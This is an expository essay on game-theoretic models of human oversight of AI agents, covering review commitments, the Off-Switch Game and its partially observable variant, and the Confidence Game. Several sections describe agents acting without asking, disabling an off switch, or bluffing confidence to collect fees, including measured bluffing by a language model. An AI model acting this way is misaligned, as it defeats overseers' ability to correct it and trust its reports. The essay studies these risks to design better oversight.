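This does no harm here, because submissions do arrive and Bayes' rule gives the human a belief about them. It matters when she has to plan for something the agent's strategy rules out. An example with unlabelled moves in *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) fits an agent that may ask for wider access. The agent can stay within its current access, ask for more to install a change it has tested, or ask for more to install one it hasn't. If it asks, the human sees the request but not whether the change was tested.

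```
Agent
├─ stay ─────────── (2, 2)
├─ ask, tested ──── Human, set Q
│    ├─ grant ───── (3, 1)
│    └─ refuse ──── (0, 0)
└─ ask, untested ── Human, set Q
     ├─ grant ───── (0, 0)
     └─ refuse ──── (1, 1)
```

The human should grant a request if she thinks it more likely than not that the agent has tested the change. In one equilibrium, the agent tests the change before asking, and she grants the request. In another, she would refuse any request because she believes that an agent that asks probably hasn't tested the change. The agent therefore stays within its access and never asks, so she never sees evidence against this belief.

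To judge her plan at Q, one needs to know what she believes there. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium is a pair $(\beta, \mu)$, where $\beta$ contains a behavioural strategy for each player and $\mu(h \mid I)$ is the probability that the player moving at information set $I$ assigns to being at node $h$. The pair must meet two conditions:

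- At every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy from there on is optimal given the beliefs at that set and the other players' strategies.
- The beliefs are consistent. There is a sequence of strategies $\beta^n$ that give every action a positive probability and converge to $\beta$, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from them converge to $\mu$:

$$\mu^n(h \mid I) = \frac{P(h \mid \beta^n)}{\sum_{h' \in I} P(h' \mid \beta^n)} \longrightarrow \mu(h \mid I).$$

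Every action in $\beta^n$ has positive probability, so play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule always applies. Osborne states that every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, and that its strategies always form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without perfect recall, a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. The definition does not include a method for finding a suitable sequence, and Cao and Dang (2025) try to provide one in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*.

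Consistency does rule out some beliefs. In another of Osborne's examples, recast here in terms of oversight, an agent has a change that is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and it can't tell which. If it withholds the change, it gets 1 and the human gets 3. If it submits the change, it gets 2 when she accepts and 0 when she rejects. She gets 1 for rejecting a harmful change, 2 for accepting a safe one, and 0 for either mistake.

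Suppose the agent withholds because the human would believe any submission to be harmful with probability 3/4 and reject it. Given that belief, rejecting is optimal for her, since it is worth 3/4 and accepting is worth 1/2. But the agent can't tell the harmful case from the harmless one, so it must be equally likely to submit by mistake in either, and every sequence of strategies leads to a belief of 1/2. Accepting is then worth 1 and rejecting 1/2. In the only sequential equilibrium, the agent submits and the human accepts.

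Consistency doesn't rule out either equilibrium in the access request game, because the agent chooses whether to test and could ask by mistake in either case. If it asks by mistake with a tested change once in a thousand times and with an untested one twice in a thousand, a request comes from a tested change with probability 1/3, and the human should refuse. The belief stays at 1/3 as both error rates shrink in the same proportion. Both equilibria are therefore sequential, and whether the payoffs are (3, 1) or (2, 2) depends on the human's belief about an event that never happens.

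The equilibrium with refusal is open to a good objection. The agent earns 2 by staying and never more than 1 by asking with an untested change. An agent that asks on purpose must therefore have tested the change, so the human should grant the request. Milchtaich makes this objection more generally, arguing that beliefs about another player's deviation should fit that player's interests, whereas sequential equilibrium restricts those beliefs only by the structure of the tree.

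His alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a strategy to be optimal under every consistent belief. Refusing does not meet this requirement, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which she grants the request. Some games, however, have no agnostic equilibrium. If the agent's payoff from staying were more than 3, for example, it would never ask, and either answer to a request would be wrong under some consistent belief.

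Trembling-hand perfection, which Selten had proposed in the *Reexamination*, builds the slips into the game by requiring every player to take every action at every information set with at least some tiny probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these altered games as the minimum probabilities go to 0. Unlike sequential equilibrium, it requires each choice to be optimal while the slips are still possible, not only in the limit.

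For example, suppose reviewing takes no effort and the agent has no wish to submit harmful changes. Only safe changes arrive, so the human does equally well by approving or reviewing, and sequential equilibrium allows both. Trembling-hand perfection allows only reviewing, because reviewing is strictly better if the agent submits a harmful change by mistake even once in a million times. If reviewing takes any effort, sufficiently rare mistakes no longer justify it, and the human approves under both concepts. The two concepts therefore differ here only when approving and reviewing are exactly tied. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, show that the two concepts coincide for all but exceptional payoffs.

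### What commitment changes

The human in the shutdown tree would do better if she could give up her freedom to be lenient. Suppose she first installs a mechanism that shuts the agent down if it deviates, and that she can't disable. If the agent sees the mechanism, it complies, and she gets 2 instead of 1.

The approval game has a less obvious version of this. Suppose the human binds herself to reviewing a fraction $r$ of submissions, and the agent knows $r$. Submitting a harmful change is then worth $1 - 2r$ to the agent. If $r$ is below 1/2, it submits everything, and the human's value is

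$$(1-r)(-0.25) + r(0.35) = -0.25 + 0.6r,$$

which stays below 0.05. If $r$ is above 1/2, only safe changes arrive, and her value is

$$\tfrac34(1 - 0.4r) = 0.75 - 0.3r.$$

Just above one half, this is about 0.6, compared with 5/12 in the Nash equilibrium.

The human reviews half of all submissions whether or not she commits to doing so. Without the commitment, some submissions must be harmful, or she would have no reason to keep reviewing. Once committed, she keeps reviewing even if no harmful changes arrive. The agent loses nothing by not submitting them, since they earned it 0 on average.

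von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a class of two-by-two games in which an inspector would rather not inspect a law-abiding party and the other party would rather break the rules when nobody inspects. It also has to be true that, at the equilibrium rate of inspection, the inspector prefers compliance to violation. The inspector should then commit to that same rate, the other party complies, and the inspector earns strictly more. If $g$ is the gain from an undetected violation and $\ell$ the loss from a detected one, both relative to compliance, the rate is

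$$r^* = \frac{g}{g + \ell}.$$

With $g = \ell = 1$, this quantity is one half. If $\ell$ rises to 3, this quantity falls to one quarter, and the human's value in the approval game rises to about 0.675. Heavier penalties help her once she can commit, although they did not help her in the Nash equilibrium.

Commitment needs its own place in the tree. The human gets a new decision at the root, and on the branch where she binds herself, a chance node replaces her later decision:

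```
Human
├─ stay free ─── approval game as before
└─ bind ──────── Chance
     ├─ safe (3/4) ──── Agent, set B1
     │    ├─ drop ───── (0, 0)
     │    └─ submit ─── Chance: review 0.51, approve 0.49
     └─ harmful (1/4) ─ Agent, set B2
          ├─ drop ───── (0, 0)
          └─ submit ─── Chance: review 0.51, approve 0.49
```

Drawing the game this way shows two requirements. The human must not have a decision node after the submission, because she would then choose to skip the review. The agent must also be able to distinguish B1 and B2 from A1 and A2, because a policy it never learns about leaves the human's value at 5/12. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or similar device whose probabilities the other party can verify.

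His main model gives the inspector a limited number of inspections to use over several periods, with at most one per period. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation. If getting caught carries no further penalty, an inspector with $m$ inspections left for $n$ periods should inspect in the next period with probability $m/n$. A human with three reviews for ten periods would review in the first period with probability 3/10, then in the second with probability 2/9 if she has used a review or 3/9 if she hasn't. She doesn't need to know whether a violation occurred in a period she skipped. If she commits to her schedule, the other party complies while inspections remain and violates freely once they run out.

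At exactly one half, the agent is indifferent about harmful changes. Textbooks assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which gives the human 0.6. But an agent that breaks the tie the other way leaves her with 0.05. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this fragility is typical. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique, and either it is not randomized or the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

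The human can fix this by reviewing slightly more than half the time, but the rate shouldn't be too close to 50%. At 51%, submitting a harmful change lowers the agent's average payoff by only 0.02, and Bulinski and colleagues warn that a follower who makes small errors, or accepts small losses, can still do serious damage near an unstable commitment. At 60%, the agent loses 0.2 by submitting a harmful change, while the human's value falls only from 0.597 to 0.57. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for the added protection.

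The agent might also commit first. If it could bind itself to submitting just under a third of harmful changes, and the human knew this, she would approve everything. The agent's value would rise from 0.75 to almost 0.83, and hers would stay close to 5/12. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat leadership as a natural role for the inspector. *Commitment versus Flexibility* also analyzes games in which the offender leads, a possibility that earlier work had dismissed because an offender can't credibly commit to an illegal act. That objection is less persuasive for software, because a model with fixed weights has fixed probabilities of acting. If a human measures those probabilities before deciding how often to review, the agent has moved first.

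### What the players have to know

Writers on game theory often assume that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that two players need much less. Their expectations of each other form a Nash equilibrium if each knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects them to do. With three or more players, the result also requires common knowledge of what the players expect and a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs.

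Under this reading, players don't have to randomize. The 1/3 in the approval game can represent the human's uncertainty about an agent that has a definite plan, and the 1/2 can represent the agent's uncertainty about the human. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium, since players can also reach one by accident.

The shutdown tree requires even less. The agent must know that the human prefers to tolerate a deviation and will act on that preference, but she doesn't need to know anything about the agent.

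For AI agents, the condition most likely to fail is that the human knows the agent's payoffs. Suppose she commits to reviewing 51% of submissions because she thinks the agent gains 1 from a harmful change that gets through, but it actually gains 2. Deterring it takes a review rate of 2/3, so it submits everything, and her value is about 0.056 instead of 0.597. Reviewing 67% would have deterred the agent in either case and left her with about 0.55.

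A modeller can represent the human's uncertainty about the agent's payoffs as a chance move in the tree that selects those payoffs and that only the agent sees. The human then needs probabilities for that move, and the standard solution assumes that the agent shares those probabilities and knows that the human holds them. Published game-tree models of AI oversight often take this form.

Even players who know all the payoffs may not know which equilibrium they are in. In the access example, the agent prefers the equilibrium in which it asks and the human grants the request, while the human prefers the one in which the agent stays within its access. If each acts on the equilibrium they prefer, the agent asks with a tested change, the human refuses, and both get 0. Aumann and Brandenburger's result doesn't help here, because it assumes that each player knows what the other expects without explaining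 how they came to know it.

### Wrong beliefs that experience doesn't correct

One answer is that players learn what to expect by playing repeatedly. But they learn only about situations that arise, so a theory based on learning can't assume their expectations are correct everywhere. Fudenberg and Levine (1991) define a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about information sets off that path may be wrong, because no player observes anything that contradicts them.

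In the shutdown tree, suppose the human would tolerate a deviation, but the agent believes she would shut it down. The agent complies, so it never finds out that it is wrong. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the agent would gain by deviating against her actual strategy. But it is a self-confirming equilibrium, and it can last as long as the agent keeps complying. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine call such false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions".

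An overseer who relies on a superstition of this kind can lose the agent's compliance if training makes the agent try random actions now and then. The agent will sooner or later deviate, see that nothing happens, and stop complying. An automatic shutdown that really operates would still deter the agent after the same experiments.

In the shutdown tree, the superstition produces an outcome that some Nash equilibrium also produces, but with three players it may not. Suppose two agents share a task. The first can continue or raise a dispute, and if it continues, the second has the same choice. If both continue, each gets 1. If either raises a dispute, the human sides with one of them without knowing which agent raised it. The agent she favors gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each agent believes that she would favor the other, both continue, and neither learns that at least one of them is wrong.

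No Nash equilibrium has that outcome. If she favors the first agent with probability $p$, a dispute is worth $3p$ to the first agent and $3(1-p)$ to the second. She cannot deter both, because $p$ would have to be at most 1/3 to deter the first and at least 2/3 to deter the second.

In the Nash equilibrium of the approval game, play reaches every information set with positive probability, so the equilibrium does not depend on false beliefs about unreached sets. But it does assume that the human has correct beliefs about the agent's play, which requires her to eventually learn which of the changes she approved were harmful. If the damage stays hidden, she can keep believing that the agent submits only safe changes and approve all of them. She would then think her expected payoff is 0.75 when it is actually −0.25.

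## What have game-tree models of AI agents and human overseers found?

Researchers have used trees like the approval game to study when an AI agent would let a human overrule it and when a human can trust what an agent reports about itself. Some have also measured how language models play such games and compared the results with the equilibrium.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that is considering a single action. The agent can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the agent off. Both players receive the same payoff, the value of the action to the human, but only she knows that value.

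Suppose the value is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4.

```
Chance
├─ value +2 (0.6) ── Agent, set R
│    ├─ act ──────── 2
│    ├─ switch off ─ 0
│    └─ wait ─────── Human, set G
│         ├─ allow ── 2
│         └─ stop ─── 0
└─ value −3 (0.4) ── Agent, set R
     ├─ act ──────── −3
     ├─ switch off ─ 0
     └─ wait ─────── Human, set B
          ├─ allow ── −3
          └─ stop ─── 0
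```

This layout, with the chance move first and the agent's two nodes in one information set, follows *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017).

Acting is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and switching off is also worth 0. If the agent waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth

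$$1.2(1-e) - 1.2e = 1.2 - 2.4e.$$

The agent should therefore wait as long as she is right more than half the time.

For the general case, let $U$ be the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the human allows it. The agent's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}.$$

Let $G = E[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected gain from good actions and $L = E[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected loss from bad ones, so that $E[U] = G - L$. A human who never errs allows exactly the good actions, which makes waiting worth $G$. Then

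$$\Delta = G - \max\{G-L,\, 0\} = \min\{G, L\}.$$

The benefit of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. By waiting, an agent that would otherwise act avoids the loss $L$, and one that would otherwise switch itself off gains $G$.

When the human errs at a constant rate $e$, the agent should wait only if

$$e < \frac{\min\{G, L\}}{G + L}.$$

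In the example, this limit is 1/2. If the probability of the good value rises to 0.9, then $G$ = 1.8 and $L$ = 0.3, and the limit falls to 1/7. An agent that is more confident in its action tolerates fewer human errors, and an agent that is certain tolerates none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

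A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper instead uses a human who allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of the natural logarithm and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, so waiting is worth about 1.0. If the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

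$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to allow actions that are more valuable.

If the human's answer didn't depend on the action's value, she would be a chance node that allows the action with a fixed probability $p$. Waiting would then be worth $pE[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The agent has a reason to wait only because the human can tell G from B and uses that knowledge.

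### What the result depends on

The 1.2 also depends on several features of the tree that are easy to change.

The payoff of $1.2$ for waiting assumes that asking the human does not reduce it. If asking reduces the payoff by $k$, waiting yields $1.2 - k$, and an agent whose human is slow to reply may have reason to go ahead without her.

Suppose the agent no longer wants only what the human wants, but also gets a private gain $b$ whenever the action happens. Acting is then worth $b$ to it, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth $0.6(2+b) = 1.2 + 0.6b$. The agent still waits as long as $b$ is below 3, because it also prefers that the bad action not happen, so the human's veto does it no harm. Human error further weakens its reason to wait. With $b = 2$, the agent stops waiting once the human errs more than one time in seven.

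The human's answer is the agent's only source of information about the value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn the value and then decide for itself. In the example, this would be worth 1.2, the same as waiting for a human who never makes mistakes and more than waiting for one who does.

Designers might try to strengthen the incentive by making the agent less certain of what people want than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this lowers the value the agent produces, and the loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

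### When the agent also knows something

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an agent has obtained code to delete some files for a human. The agent can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and the human can see whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it gives 0:

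| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The agent has one information set for each column and the human has one for each row. If the agent always asks, the human has to give the same answer for legacy and modern code on a given version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

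The agent does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks the human only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, and the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal plan, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goal. The agent can see which code it has, and her answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code on either version.

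Garber and colleagues show that if the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits. They also show that if the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, there is an optimal plan in which the agent never waits.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less. One variant has three equally likely versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask, which gives a payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking gives a payoff of 7/6, but running one type of code without asking raises it to 4/3. Seeing the whole number lets her judge the other type perfectly, but only if the agent never asks her about the first type.

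Taking information away from the agent can have the same effect. A bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs should ask when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish some from many, it should ask only when there are few.

### What communication does

In the file example, one message is enough to achieve the best possible payoff of 2. Either the agent tells the human which code it has and always leaves the decision to her, or she tells the agent which version she has and it decides alone. The payoff is the same, but only the first option keeps human oversight, so a designer who cares about oversight should have the agent report to the human.

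A limited communication channel has a less predictable effect on how often the agent waits for the human. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent can make three different observations, two of them rare. With no messages available, it should always wait. With two messages, it can tell the human which rare observation it made and act alone after the common one, so it almost never waits. With three messages, it can report every observation and always wait again. Under the published payoffs, however, always waiting does just as well with two messages as acting alone after the common observation, so the example doesn't quite prove that two messages should make the agent wait less. Changing two of the payoffs slightly (from −1 to −0.75 before scaling) breaks the tie in favour of acting alone.

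The agent's decision to ask can itself give the human information. In the file example, a human who knows the agent's plan can infer from any question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who makes no such inference and answers as if the agent always asked. Most of the odd effects remain, and giving the human more information can now also lower the payoff, so the agent may have a reason to keep her less informed.

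They describe an agent that acts without asking as avoiding shutdown. In the tree, the branch "act" covers both running a harmless script without permission and disabling the off switch. The file example is good evidence that asking about everything can be wasteful, but weaker evidence that a helpful agent would resist being turned off, since a real agent could run the script and leave the switch alone.

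### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent whose interests differ from the user's because it earns a fee whenever she uses it. The game has two rounds, each with a task worth 1 to the user. She can do the task herself at a cost of 0.5 and always succeed, or delegate it for a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. It sees whether the task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. The user should delegate if she thinks the chance of success is above 0.6.

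The human overseer doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The overseer sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task. In the game tree, delegating therefore splits her second-round information sets by outcome, while doing the task herself leaves them merged.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium for a strategic agent. If the user expected honesty, she would take high confidence to mean the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, and keep her trust even if it failed.

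How often the agent bluffs depends on the weight $\delta$ it gives the first fee, with $1-\delta$ on the second. If a failure would cost it the second fee, bluffing on a hard task gains $\delta$ and loses $0.85(1-\delta)$, in units of the fee. In equilibrium, the agent therefore bluffs every time if $\delta$ is above about 0.46 and only some of the time if $\delta$ is below that. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it always bluffs, whatever $\delta$ is.

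Arghal and colleagues compared a language model with this theory by putting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. They paired 25 combinations of user beliefs with each of four values of $\delta$, and asked for 20 reports on each kind of task in each of the 100 cases. The prompt gave the true probability of success, so misreports couldn't result from the model misjudging its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

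The user's initial trust was high enough for the theory to make a prediction in 16 of the 25 belief combinations. The table gives the share of hard tasks on which the agent claims high confidence in those combinations:

| If the agent bluffs and fails | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User still trusts it | Measured | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
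| User stops trusting it | Measured | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The close match at the lower left is a coincidence produced by averaging. The equilibrium rates behind the 57% range from 14% to 93%, depending on what the user believes, while the measured rates stay between 52% and 62%. The language model bluffs more once $\delta$ passes the threshold, as the theory predicts when a failure would lose it the user's trust, but it also does so when a failure would have no consequences for it.

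The prompt also asked the language model what payoff it expected from each report, and its answers help to explain the differences. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. However, these payoffs were too pessimistic. On average, they implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, in cases where she was certain to delegate. The model was therefore choosing sensibly given a poor forecast of the user's behaviour.

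The 56% is not a rate of spontaneous lying, because the prompt told the language model that it was a strategic agent, that it should maximise its fees, and that a strategic agent's report need not be true. No user took part; the researchers calculated her responses and collected only first-round reports. Four other wordings of the prompt produced bluffing rates from 62% to 86%.

A second experiment removed the stated probabilities. The language model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and reported its confidence, once in a plain prompt and once as a player in the game. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points in the plain prompt and by 19.2 points in the game. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the gap in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

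Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports from the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs and responded optimally, she would recover only 29% of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because a high report no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones.

### How language models play other sequential games

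Language models also mix strategic play with departures from equilibrium in older games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. By backward induction, the second player should accept any positive amount. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews several studies in which language models reject low offers, much as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers.

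A language model that rejects an offer may have used backward induction correctly but with preferences that include fairness, in which case the experimenter has put the wrong payoffs at the ends of the tree. The centipede game has the same ambiguity. Two players take turns either to take the larger share of a pot and end the game or to pass, and under backward induction the first player should take at once. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses two six-move versions, one of which ends in an equal split if nobody takes. The equal split encourages players to keep passing, but the equilibrium is the same in both versions. The study therefore varies how much weight the language model gives to the other player's payoff, which is more informative than counting departures from equilibrium.

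The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, each played for five to twenty rounds. The models played against fixed strategies, copies of themselves and one another. They converged on rational play in competition, but how they cooperated varied between developers and between model generations. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, because games that reward cooperation often have several equilibria.

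*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) computes the exact equilibrium of a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. A challenger gains 4 for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging a true claim, so challengers are indifferent when one claim in three is a bluff. This is the equilibrium bluffing rate for every claim that can be challenged. The language models played differently from one another, so a result for one of them, such as gpt-oss-120b in the Confidence Game, may not hold for the others.

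In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), reasoning models estimated the payoffs of unfamiliar games. They simulated play in some of the games, but more often used other methods, such as drawing analogies with known games or trying to calculate the payoffs directly. Language models may therefore not be solving the game tree.

### Chosen payoffs and an idealised human

All of these results follow from chosen payoffs and a hypothetical human, which is a stronger objection to some of them than to others. Garber and colleagues use their examples to refute general rules, such as the rule that a better-informed human always makes the agent defer more. One counterexample is enough for that, even with invented payoffs. It can't show how often the rule fails, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble situations that arise in practice. Hadfield-Menell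 and colleagues recommend that designers build agents that are uncertain about their objectives. That advice works only if the real agent and human are close enough to the ones in the tree.

Some researchers have modelled a less ideal human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives her bounded rationality, and Garber and colleagues model a human who draws no inferences from being asked. A language model is a poor substitute for a human overseer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested language models' predictions against 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games, and concluded that the training that makes models helpful pushes their predictions away from what people do and towards what they ought to do.

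The usual reply to the sceptic is that a game tree states its assumptions explicitly, so others can check them. For example, the first version of the audit of strategic reasoning derived a target bluffing rate of 0.340 from payoffs that differed from those in the game the language models had played. The second version corrects the payoffs and computes a new equilibrium. An informal argument about whether language models bluff too much would not have specified payoffs, so readers could not have found this kind of error.

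This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show which payoffs are right. The prompt specified them in the Confidence Game experiment, and the researchers chose them in the off-switch models. A modeller can at least report how far the payoffs could move before the conclusion changes. For example, if the human never errs, the agent keeps waiting for the human until the private gain $b$ reaches 3. None of these studies measures $b$ for a deployed agent.

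## Should an agent that forgets keep to its plan?

An agent with perfect recall has no reason to abandon its best plan partway through. An absentminded agent can seem to have such a reason even if its preferences haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with a driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed.

### The absentminded driver

The driver is in a bar, planning his trip home. To get there, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and at either one he can't recall whether he has already passed the other.

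```
First exit (Driver, set D)
├─ exit ─────── 0
└─ continue ─── Second exit (Driver, set D)
     ├─ exit ─────── 4
     └─ continue ─── 1
```

Both decision nodes lie in one information set, so a pure strategy must have the same action at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so the best pure plan is to always continue, which takes him to the motel. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these two plans doesn't help, because neither gets him home.

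He can do better by randomising separately at each exit. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

With a fair coin at each exit, this is 1.25. The maximum is at $p = 2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3.

Isbell proved in 1957 that a lone agent can gain from randomising in this way only if it is absentminded. If no path visits an information set twice, the probability of each path contains at most one factor from that set. The expected payoff is then a weighted average of the values of the actions there, plus a constant, so putting all the probability on the best action can't lower it. Repeating this for every information set produces a pure strategy that is at least as good as the original. The probability of the driver's route home contains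 two factors from the same set, $p$ and $1-p$, so the best value of $p$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Conversely, Piccione and Rubinstein show that in any tree with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs makes randomising strictly better. The modeller picks a path on which the agent acts differently on two visits to the same information set, then assigns a payoff of 1 to the path's end point and 0 to all others. No pure strategy can reach that end point, but a strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes will.

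### Why he wants to change his mind

Suppose the driver has no way to randomise and plans to continue both times. This plan takes him past both exits, so when he comes to one, he thinks it is equally likely to be either. Exiting is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But a driver who exits on this reasoning would have done so at the first exit. He must therefore be at the first exit now, and should continue.

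The ability to randomise removes the circle but not the wish to change the plan. If he continues with probability 2/3, then over many trips he reaches the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time. When he comes to an exit, the probability that it is the first is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2/3} = 0.6.$$

Now suppose he can reset his whole strategy, replacing 2/3 with a new probability $p$ that applies both here and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, the new strategy is worth $4p - 3p^2$. If he is at the second, it is worth $4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p$. On average it is worth

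$$0.6(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This expected payoff is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan of $p = 2/3$. The driver knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, yet now that he is at one, he wants to halve his probability of continuing.

Following this advice regularly would be a mistake, because continuing with probability 1/3 throughout the trip is worth only 1. The reset lowers the driver's expected payoff by 1/3 at the first exit and raises it by 1 at the second. Weighted by his beliefs about which exit he is at, these changes average to a gain of 0.2. But a driver who always reasons this way resets at the first exit and takes the loss. He never gets the gain at the second exit, because that requires having driven past the first one on the old plan.

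A more careful driver would allow for having made the same change earlier. If he believes he has been continuing with probability $p$ so far, the best value to reset to is $2/3 - p/2$, which equals $p$ only when $p = 4/9$. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the agent never reaches an information set at which a different strategy for the rest of the problem would be worth more. Here the only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9. It is worth about 1.19 from the start, which is less than the best plan, so the best plan is not time consistent.

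### Controlling only the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. According to the summary of their argument in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), the driver can determine only what he does at the exit where he is. He knows that whatever reasoning applies at one exit also applies at the other, but he can't use it to control what he does at the other exit.

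To see what follows, let $q$ be the probability of continuing at the other exit and $p$ the probability he chooses now. If he is at the first exit, his choice is worth $p(4 - 3q)$, because he must get past this exit and then follow $q$ at the next. If he is at the second, it is worth $4 - 3p$. With his beliefs based on $q$, the average is

$$\frac{p(4 - 3q) + q(4 - 3p)}{1+q} = \frac{4q + (4 - 6q)\,p}{1+q}.$$

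At $q = 2/3$, the coefficient of $p$ is zero, so every choice is worth 1.6. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver therefore gains nothing by departing from his plan. If he had planned to continue with a probability above 2/3, he would now want to exit, and if he had planned on a probability below 2/3, he would want to continue. So 2/3 is the only plan he would have no reason to change.

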